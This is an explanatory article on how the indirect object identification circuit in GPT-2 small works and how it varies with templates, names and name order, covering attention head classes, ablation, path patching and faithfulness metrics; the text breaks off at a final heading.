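# How the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in GPT-2 Small Changes with Template, Names and Word Order

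## What is the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, when the giver's name has already appeared twice. Most readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has only 12 layers, with 12 attention heads in each, so researchers can examine it part by part. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the ability to 26 of the 144 heads and described what each group of them does. Their proposed mechanism, which they call a circuit, became a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network runs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues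 (2025) chose IOI as one of the four tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for the field's methods, because researchers had already studied it heavily.

Wang and colleagues measured each attention head's effect over prompts built from 15 sentence templates, many names and two name orders, and included heads in the circuit based on their mean effect. The circuit therefore describes average behavior, and a single prompt may not use all 26 heads in the way the average suggests.

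### The task and its labels

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. An IOI prompt contains two names. The indirect object (IO) is the right answer. The subject (S) is the wrong answer and appears twice, first at S1 and again at S2. The circuit also depends on S1+1, the token just after S1, and END, the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The indirect object comes first in ABBA prompts, and the subject comes first in BABA prompts.

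| | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| IO | Mary (first name) | Mary (second name) |
| S1 | John, before "went" | John, before "and" |
| S1+1 | went | and |
| S2 | John, before "gave" | John, before "gave" |
| END | to (last word) | to (last word) |

The right answer is Mary either way. Only the opening clause changes, and with it the word that falls on S1+1.

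Researchers score an answer by its logit difference, which is the logit of IO minus the logit of S. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a candidate token before it converts scores to probabilities. A positive difference means that the model ranks the right name higher. Because probabilities are proportional to exponentials of logits, a difference of *x* makes IO *e* to the power *x* times as probable as S. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for a widely used software library, gives a BABA example in which John hands Mary a bottle of milk. "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" has 15.35, a difference of 2.74, and their probabilities are 70% and 4.5%. The word "the" has a logit of 15.38, slightly above "John", so the model also has to predict whether a name comes next. The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names.

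Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56. GPT-2 small ranked IO above S on 99.3% of them.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, for each token in the prompt. It starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Each layer then reads the stream and adds to it, using attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at one position at a time). Only attention heads move information between positions, so the model needs them to get "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the blank at the end.

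A head computes a query from the residual stream at its current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head then sums the values according to those weights and adds the result to the stream at its current position. The queries and keys therefore determine how much the head copies from each position, while the content it copies comes from the values. If *x* stands for the residual stream, the attention pattern is softmax(*x*ᵀW_QK *x*), and the head's output applies that pattern to W_OV *x*. W_QK and W_OV are fixed after training, but *x* changes with the prompt.

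An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by writing something that ends up in the later head's query, keys or values. Suppose a head at END has a query that matches names in general. It will attend to "Mary" and "John" alike. To make it favour "Mary", an earlier component has to change that query or the keys at the two names. In the IOI circuit, four heads change the query in this way, passing on information from nine earlier heads.

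### Cutting a circuit out of a model

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the source of a behaviour. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give the usual formal definition, in which the model is a graph and a circuit is a subgraph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and the edges are direct causal routes from one component to another. Wang and colleagues treat a head at each token position as a separate node, and their circuit contains 1.1% of these head-position pairs.

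The circuit includes no MLPs, although the task needs them. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in their circuit experiments. In a separate test, they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, and the mean logit difference fell to −1.1. They used the circuit to explain how information about names moves between positions, and took the processing within each position as given.

To test such a proposal, researchers switch off, or ablate, everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Ablating a head means replacing its output with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. They found that replacing it with zero gave noisy results. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual average output. Their reference prompts, which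 they call the ABC distribution, use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and no answer is right. They averaged over each template separately, because a given token position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever stays constant. It removes the identity of the names and the fact that one of them is a duplicate, but keeps the fact that the sentence calls for a name at the end. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) therefore argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if they want only the choice between names. A third option, resample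 ablation, takes the replacement activations from one other prompt instead of an average.

Ablation shows that a head matters without showing whom it feeds. For that Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces what one head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other effects alone. The procedure takes an IOI prompt and its ABC counterpart:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
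2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sending head's output swapped for its ABC value and all other heads frozen at their IOI values. Record what the receiving heads would now take in as query, key or value.
3. Run the IOI prompt a last time, overwrite only those recorded inputs, and let everything after them recompute.

The change in logit difference measures how much the route matters. Freezing the other heads in the middle step excludes indirect routes through a third head. Simple activation patching instead swaps a component's output for everything downstream at once. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 prompt pairs.

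### What the heads do, in order of computation

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards, starting with the heads that write directly to the output and then finding, stage by stage, which earlier heads fed them. They describe the computation, which runs forwards, as a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs more than once, and output the remaining name. The algorithm does not depend on the wording of the sentence or on which name comes first.

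Seven classes of heads carry it out. Head 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
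| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies by head |

The model has two routes for detecting that "John" has occurred before. The direct route uses duplicate token heads. At S2, heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to S1 and write a signal (content that a later head reads) indicating that the token is a repeat and where its earlier copy is. The same two heads attend strongly to earlier copies of the current token on strings of random tokens, so the behaviour is not limited to names. Head 0.10 fits the class less well. It spreads some attention over the tokens between S1 and S2, and it did not stand out on the random strings.

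The other route has two stages. At S1+1 ("went" or "and"), heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token and add to the residual stream the information that it was "John". When "John" appears again at S2, the induction heads match it to that information and attend to S1+1. In other contexts, induction heads continue repeated text. After a token A has been followed by B, they raise the score of B when A appears again. In the IOI circuit, their output acts as a pointer to S1 and a second sign of duplication. Wang and colleagues did not establish how this pointing works inside the heads. Two of the four induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, pass the standard tests for induction. The other two, 5.8 and 5.9, have less distinct attention patterns, and 5.8 places less than a tenth of its attention on S1+1.

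Both the duplicate token route and the induction route contribute to the circuit's performance. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit alone has a mean logit difference of about 3.1. This fell to 0.60 when they removed the three duplicate token heads, and to 0.97 when they removed the four induction heads instead.

The heads described so far act at S1+1 and S2, but the model makes its prediction at END. The four S-inhibition heads carry information from S2 to END. From END, they place an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2 and read, through their values, what the duplicate token and induction heads wrote there. They add this to the residual stream at END, where it enters the queries of the name movers. This signal contains both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. When Wang and colleagues patched the route from all four S-inhibition heads to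 the name movers' queries, the name movers attended less to IO and more to S1. The four heads differ in strength. With all of them missing, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24; restoring 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01, while restoring 7.3 alone raises it only to 0.43.

In the algorithm's second step, removing the duplicate, the name movers attend less to "John", but the name stays in the residual stream at both its positions.

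Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 then copy the name. Their average attention to IO is 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. Wang and colleagues checked that these heads copy names in general by passing the residual stream at a name's position through each head's W_OV matrix and on to the output. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In independent measurements by TransformerLens on eight prompts, the information that decides the answer likewise sits at S2 in the early layers and moves to END in layers 7 and 8, and nearly all of the logit difference appears at the attention heads of layer 9.

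Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name movers, also attend to IO but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that they might help the model hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general explanation. When earlier layers predict a token that has appeared in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. This accounts for 76.9% of what 10.7 does across the text tested. The same thing happens in an IOI prompt. The name movers promote "Mary", which is in the context, so 10.7 lowers its logit, though not enough to change the top prediction.

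### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the eight remaining heads by accident. They knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had found every one, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their output. Some heads that had contributed almost nothing now raised the score of IO. The negative name movers reduced it less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, even began to raise it.

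Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup name mover if it belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the knockout, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight heads that qualified (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and writes against it.

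McDougall and colleagues separated two processes behind this compensation. In the first, the negative heads have less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting "Mary", which accounts for 39% of the compensation. In the second, the backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. Wang and colleagues suggested that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network. This remains a hypothesis, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

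This compensation makes it hard to say which heads the model uses for a given prompt. A head can be idle when the model runs normally but essential once another head is removed, so the answer depends on whether the experimenter has already removed any heads.

### How closely the circuit matches the model

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's score when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Researchers use three formulas for it. In these formulas, F(M) is the full model's mean logit difference, F(C) is the circuit's, and F(∅) is that of the model with every component ablated.

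- Absolute gap: |F(M) − F(C)|. A perfect match scores 0.
- Simple ratio: F(C) / F(M), often given as a percentage. A perfect match scores 100%.
- Normalised ratio: (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)). A perfect match scores 1, and a circuit no better than the ablated baseline scores 0.

A faithfulness score means little unless its formula and ablation method are given. Wang and colleagues report the absolute gap, which was 0.46 out of 3.56, or 13%, so they say the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Miller and colleagues express the same result as a simple ratio, which they call "logit difference recovered". Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues use the normalised ratio, which can rise above 1, when the circuit separates the two names more widely than the full model does, and can fall below 0. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the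 circuit's 26 heads on the normalised ratio at 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation.

A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit is the right one. Wang and colleagues built a deliberately naive circuit from 13 of their heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. A circuit with missing heads can score well because the effects of the omissions can cancel out. For example, removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, and this increase can offset the loss from leaving out helpful heads. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a similar problem with circuits found by automated search. The worse of two circuits sometimes had the higher faithfulness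 score, even when both were the same size and came from the same method.

For this reason, researchers still compare new circuits with the original head classes as well. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, measured how many of 15 canonical IOI heads each of six search algorithms recovered. The highest recovery was 67%, but that algorithm's circuit scored only 0.217 for faithfulness when everything outside it was set to zero. Another algorithm recovered 60% of the heads, and its circuit scored 0.883.

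Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which they call completeness. If the circuit C contains everything the model M uses, removing the same heads from both should affect their performance equally. The incompleteness score |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should therefore be small for every subset K of the circuit's heads. The test can detect redundant mechanisms missing from the circuit. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which suffices, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But when that mechanism is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works.

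There are too many subsets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried removing random sets of heads, whole classes, and sets built by a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible. The full circuit did well on random sets and whole classes, and the naive circuit did not, which is the best argument for including the extra 13 heads. But the full circuit also did badly on the sets from the greedy search, with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56 (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). One such set is 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2. These sets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

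They also tested minimality, which is whether every head in the circuit is needed. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting, although several of the backup heads were barely above that threshold.

The failed completeness test and the model's errors both suggest that some of the computation may happen outside the 26 heads. Zhang and colleagues examined the 884 prompts, out of a sample of 100,000, on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. With mean ablation, the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of these errors, though it agreed with the model on nearly all the prompts that the model gets right. The 26 heads therefore describe how GPT-2 small usually succeeds much better than they describe what it does on each prompt.

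### Four ways a circuit can vary between prompts

The claim that the circuit "changes" from one prompt to another can mean several things, and experiments that detect one kind of change may miss the others.

GPT-2 small may use different heads on different prompts. Head 9.9 might do most of the copying on one prompt and head 10.0 on another. Ablating one head at a time on each prompt can show this, provided that backup heads do not compensate for the ablated head.

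Prompts may also use the same heads with different edges between them. Suppose duplicate token head 3.0 and S-inhibition heads 7.9 and 8.10 are active on two prompts, but 3.0 feeds 7.9 on one and 8.10 on the other. A list of important heads would be identical for both prompts, but path patching would show that the edges differ.

The edges may also be the same and differ only in strength. Cutting the edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6 might lower the logit difference by 1.0 on one prompt and by 0.2 on another. Such a difference is easy to mistake for a change of edges, because most methods keep only the highest-ranked edges, and an edge near the cut-off may be kept for one prompt and dropped for another. Averaging over prompts hides the difference altogether. As Rai and colleagues point out, the standard automated workflow averages each edge's score over the whole dataset before selecting edges,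 so it returns one circuit however much the individual prompts differ.

Finally, two prompts may use the same heads and edges at the same strength but carry different signals. An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from "John" by writing either which name or which position to avoid. Ablating the head removes the signal and does the same damage in both cases. To tell the two signals apart, an experimenter has to change the name while holding its position fixed, or the reverse.

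## How varied were the prompts behind the circuit, and how much did the model's answers vary?

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling slots in 15 sentence templates, each in two name orders. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every one of these words is a single token, so all prompts from one template have the same length and the same kind of word at each position. Here are three of the templates with their slots filled, in BABA order:

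| Prompt | Structure | What varies besides the names |
|---|---|---|
| Then, John and Mary had a lot of fun at the store. John gave a drink to | Two sentences | Place and object |
| While John and Mary were commuting to the store, John gave a drink to | Dependent clause, then main clause | Place and object |
| Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to | Two main clauses | Nothing |

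Most of the other templates change only the activity or the opening word, and six of the 15 begin with "Then". Wang and colleagues describe an IOI sentence as a dependent clause followed by a main clause in which one person gives the other something. Only five templates fit that description exactly. Nine consist of two sentences, and two end in "said to", so nobody is given an object.

The templates still have much in common. Each one joins two people's names with "and" near the start, repeats one name as the subject of the last clause, and stops after "to". The word after S1 is always "and" in BABA prompts and a verb in ABBA prompts. The repeated name comes 8 to 12 tokens after S1 in BABA order, and two fewer in ABBA order.

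Because the prompts are so uniform, different rules give the same answer, "Mary", on all of them. A model could choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause, which is how Wang and colleagues define the task. It could also choose the name that occurs only once, which is the algorithm they attribute to the circuit. We can't tell from the model's answers which rule it follows.

Uniform prompts may also make heads look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant components. They expect redundancy to be more common when researchers study a narrow slice of a model's training data, as their own paper does. Two name movers that seem interchangeable on IOI prompts could behave differently on other text.

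### Averaging over all the templates

Wang and colleagues averaged head effects, attention and faithfulness over the whole prompt set. This is useful because GPT-2 small is biased towards some names regardless of the sentence. In an example from TransformerLens, a constant term in the model's last normalisation step raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary". Such biases cancel out in the average if each name is the right answer as often as the wrong one.

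Averaging also hides differences in how much a head matters from prompt to prompt. If removing a head halves the logit difference on one template and has no effect on the other 14, its average effect is about 3%. The head looks minor, although the model depends on it for that template. Similarly, if removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on BABA prompts and has no effect on ABBA prompts, the average drop is 0.5, the same as for a head whose removal lowers it by 0.5 in both orders.

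*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports a case of this kind. Its author was studying IOI with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. One feature of the attention output seemed important when the author measured its average effect over all the IOI prompts, but its activations showed that it was involved only in the BABA prompts. The author recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its mean, but warns that the variance alone does not explain why the effect varies.

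A whole circuit can be a mixture in the same way. Rai and colleagues showed this by combining two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, handles by different mechanisms. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model recalls which object is in which box. On the normalised ratio, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They then searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of the two tasks. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. 98% of its edges were in at least one of the single-task circuits.

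Rai and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small when they mixed IOI with a task of continuing a repeated list of names. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness on a varied dataset even if it contains several mechanisms that each handle only some of the prompts. This may not be true of the original 15 templates, since they differ from each other much less than addition differs from entity binding.

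### What ablation leaves in place

The ablation averages had a narrower scope, because Wang and colleagues took them within each template. For head *h* at position *p* in a prompt from template *t*, the replacement is

mean of *h*'s output at *p*, over ABC prompts from *t*.

This value is the same for every prompt from one template but differs between templates, so an ablated head still carries information about the template.

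In the "long argument" template only the names vary, so the ablation preserves the effect of every other word, including the verb "said". In the "commuting" template the place and the object also vary, so the ablation averages them out too. In both templates, heads outside the circuit can still convey the positions of the two opening names. If GPT-2 small uses some of those heads to adapt its computation to the template, that adaptation survives the ablation, and the circuit benefits from heads it doesn't contain. The 87% faithfulness figure therefore measures how well the 26 heads choose between two names when the rest of the model still supplies the template's fixed information.

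Keeping the grammar intact in this way is reasonable for isolating the choice of name, but it leaves any template-specific part of the mechanism unexplained.

Ablation does, however, remove information about name order from the heads outside the circuit. An ABC prompt has three different names, so it is neither ABBA nor BABA, and an average over such prompts contains no information about which order the original prompt had.

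The averages were also rough. Miller and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues used only about seven reference prompts per template. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rises with the number of reference prompts. In a shorter account of the same work, they suspect that the small number was an oversight, because the code divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates. An average over so few prompts still reflects the particular names in them, and they suggest that this pushes the model toward particular wrong answers.

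### How much the answers varied

The researchers who discovered the circuit put the standard deviation of the logit difference at about 40% and said they had no good hypotheses to explain it. They thought each template probably used a subtly different circuit, in ways they did not understand, and that the one they had found was probably the most active across the whole set. When a reader asked whether this made the circuit incomplete, one of them agreed that in this sense it did. They had always averaged over the full distribution and had not investigated what differs between examples. They expected each template's circuit to be a variation on the published one but had not tested this.

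The logit difference has a mean of 3.56 and a standard deviation of 40% of that, or about 1.4. Prompts within one standard deviation of the mean therefore have logit differences from about 2.1 to 5.0. At the low end, the model gives the right name 8 times the probability of the wrong one, and at the high end about 145 times. If the logit differences were normally distributed, about 0.6% of them would fall below zero. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the wrong name a higher probability on 0.7% of prompts, so the errors could simply be the lower tail of this variation.

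The same spread appears in very small samples. TransformerLens ran GPT-2 small on four sentences, each with either of the two people as the giver. Here are the logit differences:

| Opening names, place and object | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, shops, bag | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| Tom and James, park, ball | 2.71 | 3.80 |
| Dan and Sid, shops, apple | 1.72 | 5.28 |
| Martin and Amy, park, drink | 2.60 | 5.77 |

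The eight scores average 3.55, almost exactly Wang and colleagues' mean, but only the first row has both scores close to it. The BABA prompt scores higher in every row. Changing the giver also changes the right answer, so some of the gap may come from the names themselves. In the first row, the model's constant preference for "John" raises the ABBA score, because "John" is the correct answer there, and lowers the BABA score. Without that preference, the scores would be about 2.2 for ABBA and 4.3 for BABA.

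The word lists are short enough to test every combination. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) did so for the BABA templates, which produce about 9 million sentences. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher on 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 sentences, and the errors were concentrated on certain names. GPT-2 medium and large failed on only 0.044% and 0.064% of the same sentences, so the sentences are rarely too confusing to complete. The small model's error rate is about twice the one Wang and colleagues found with both name orders, even though BABA prompts had the larger logit differences in the table above. Differences in set-up between the two studies may be responsible.

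The circuit's match to the model also varies from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues calculated, for each prompt, the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme values can arise simply because the full model's logit difference is close to zero, which makes the percentage enormous. The wide middle range is harder to dismiss, and they conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a high mean, because otherwise prompts on which it overshoots may be compensating for prompts on which it falls short.

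### Accuracy on other forms of prompt

The original templates cover a small fraction of the ways to pose this problem in English. Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 500 prompts in each of several forms. The table shows how each form differs from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Form | Difference | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | None | Mary | 98.8% |
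| BABA | John comes first in the opening clause | Mary | 99.6% |
| Passive | Ends with "John was given drink by" | Mary | 94.8% |
| Letter labels | "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names, and the prompt ends with "Person" | The unrepeated letter | 99.8% |
| Extra sentence | "Mary was talking on the phone" precedes the giving | Mary | 68.4% |
| Three people | Mary, John and Sam go to the store, and John and Mary give the drink | Sam | 60.8% |

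Accuracy on the two original name orders differs by four prompts out of 500, too few to show that one order is harder. Changing the template can lower accuracy by more than that, even when the task stays the same. *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't* found that the model preferred the right name 95.4% of the time on eight new templates like "Later, John and Mary went to Cedar Park".

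The passive prompts reverse the roles, so that Mary gives the drink and John receives it. The right answer is therefore no longer an indirect object, but it is still the name that occurs once. GPT-2 small gets most of these prompts right, as one would expect if it relies on which name is repeated and not on who receives what.

In the prompts with the extra sentence, both names occur twice before the blank, so the published algorithm would discard both and have nothing left to output. The model still answers correctly on more than two thirds of these prompts, so it must be using some other information. In the prompts with three people, John and Mary each occur twice and Sam occurs once, so the algorithm should work, yet GPT-2 small does worst on this form. Part of the drop may come from having two wrong names to avoid instead of one. The wording doesn't explain either low score, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct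 scored 100% on all six forms.

Accuracy can't establish that the model uses one mechanism for the forms on which it scores close to 100%, or that this mechanism fails on the others. It measures only whether the right name got a higher logit than the wrong one, so a logit difference of 1.72 counts the same as one of 5.77. The model answers all eight TransformerLens prompts correctly, so accuracy would show no variation among them.

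Different heads can also produce nearly the same score, since the backup heads can largely make up for missing name movers. GPT-2 small could therefore be equally accurate on two forms of prompt while relying on the name movers for one and the backup heads for the other.

Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with a list task, in which GPT-2 small reads a list such as "David Mary John Sam Rachel" several times and has to supply the last name when the final repetition stops just before it. The model scores 100% on this task, within about a percentage point of its score on ABBA and BABA prompts, but each task's circuit performs poorly on the other task.

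A fall in accuracy also does not prove that the mechanism has changed. The model may use the same heads on the extra-sentence prompts, with the second "Mary" giving them a repetition signal that conflicts with the one from "John".

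## Does the circuit find the repeated name by its position or by which name it is?

The circuit uses both the name and its position, but position matters more. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals. The token signal lowers the name movers' attention to the repeated name wherever it occurs, while the position signal lowers their attention to the place where the repeated name first appeared, regardless of which name is there.

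In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the token signal steers the name movers away from "John", and the position signal steers them away from the second name. Both signals lead to "Mary", so we can't tell from the model's answer which one it used. To separate them, Wang and colleagues used activation patching to replace the S-inhibition heads' output with the output from the same heads on donor prompts where one or both signals differed.

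### Six sets of patched prompts

Wang and colleagues made the donor prompts with three changes to the original:

- The name flip replaces both names with random ones and keeps the pattern, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The repeated name is still in second place, but it is no longer "John".
- The IO–S1 swap exchanges the two opening names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". "John" is still the repeated name, but it now comes first.
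- Replacing S2 with IO gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now "Mary" is the repeated name, and it comes first, so both signals are inverted.

Combining these changes gives all six pairings of a position signal (original or inverted) with a token signal (original, random or inverted). The table shows the donors for our example, but the measured logit differences are averages over Wang and colleagues' whole prompt set. The last two columns compare these averages with a formula explained below.

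| Opening names, then giver, in the donor | Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Predicted | Measured minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
| Alice and Bob, Bob | Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| John and Mary, Mary | Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| John and Mary, John | Inverted | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
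| Bob and Alice, Bob | Inverted | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| Mary and John, Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

The patch always goes into the original prompt, so "Mary" is the right answer in every row. A negative value means the model gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

In the two rows where the signals conflict, the model prefers the name favoured by the position signal. With the donor "John and Mary, Mary", the position signal favours "Mary" and the token signal favours "John", and the model prefers "Mary" by 1.77. With "John and Mary, John", each signal favours the other name, and the model prefers "John" by 0.99. When both signals are inverted, the name movers attend to S1 and copy it, and the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally prefers the right one.

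### Adding the two effects

Wang and colleagues summarised the six results with a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. Token is 1 for the original signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted one. For the donor "John and Mary, John", the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value is −0.99.

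According to the formula, inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.62, which divides the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 100. Inverting the token signal lowers it by 1.98, which divides the odds by about 7.

All six measured values are higher than predicted, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would correct this. The coefficients would stay the same, because the six sets pair each position signal with each token signal exactly once. The average error would fall from 0.28 to 0.10, or from about 8% of the baseline to 3%. (Wang and colleagues give 7% for the formula without a constant.)

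The constant would represent a slight preference for IO that doesn't depend on what the S-inhibition heads write. Such a preference is possible because the rest of the model still processes the original prompt.

The two effects are not perfectly additive. Inverting the token signal lowers the logit difference by 1.78 when the position signal is the original one and by 2.17 when it is inverted. The formula also describes averages, so the circuit could rely on the two signals in quite different proportions on individual prompts.

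The IO–S1 swap is the most relevant to how the circuit varies between prompts, because it turns an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt. GPT-2 small usually completes both with "Mary", but inserting S-inhibition output from one order into the other reverses the answer. Even if the two orders use exactly the same heads, those heads carry different signals.

### What counts as a position?

The position signal could depend on where S1 is in the whole prompt, how far it is from S2, or whether it is the first or second name.

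Wang and colleagues tested whether the absolute position of S1 matters by using donor prompts with longer prefixes, which moved both occurrences of the name later but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after, so the absolute position doesn't seem to matter. They expect the signal to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2, but say they don't have a complete answer.

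A longer prefix also leaves the order of the names unchanged, so this test can't separate the effect of distance from that of order. Swapping IO and S1 can't either, because it moves S1 from second place to first and two tokens farther from S2.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found evidence, mainly in GPT-2 small, that the circuit uses the order of the names. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's W_OV matrix into 64 components. Each component reads one direction in the residual stream and writes a multiple of one fixed vector. In each S-inhibition head, one or two components were much more strongly connected to name mover 9.9 than the rest.

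They then replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with multiples of the vector from one such component, on 100 ABBA and 100 BABA prompts. Positive multiples made head 9.9 avoid the second name, and negative multiples made it avoid the first, regardless of which name was the right answer. The vector came from the model's weights and contained no information about the names in the prompt or the distance between them, so a position signal alone is enough to redirect a name mover.

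This result is easier to explain if the signal represents order rather than distance. In Wang and colleagues' templates, S1 and S2 can be eight tokens apart in either name order, so a fixed distance wouldn't consistently pick out the first or the second name. But distance could still explain the result if Merullo and colleagues' prompts were all similar in length.

Merullo and colleagues also tested longer lists, in which the model reads several objects, then the same objects with one missing, and has to name the missing one. Changing one component could direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object, but changing three together, from different S-inhibition heads, could direct it to any object in a short list. The settings that selected each object formed separate regions, arranged by the object's place in the list. These regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Setting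 the components to the region for the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. The position signal in IOI may therefore be a two-item case of a more general way of indexing lists.

### Where the signals come from

Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads using donor prompts with a different position signal. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When the donor prompts had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore supply most of the position signal but little of the token signal.

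The token signal probably has a simpler source. The residual stream at S2 starts with a vector for the token "John". The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, so they can read the name there without another head copying it.

Some earlier heads also affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, which changes how much the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Wang and colleagues found that heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 help the model through these keys, and suggested that they amplify the position signal. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 have the opposite effect through the keys, but help through the values.

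Merullo and colleagues found that two components of head 3.0 are much more strongly connected to the S-inhibition heads than its other components are. Adding or subtracting these components' output at either of the opening names changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

### A single direction for name order

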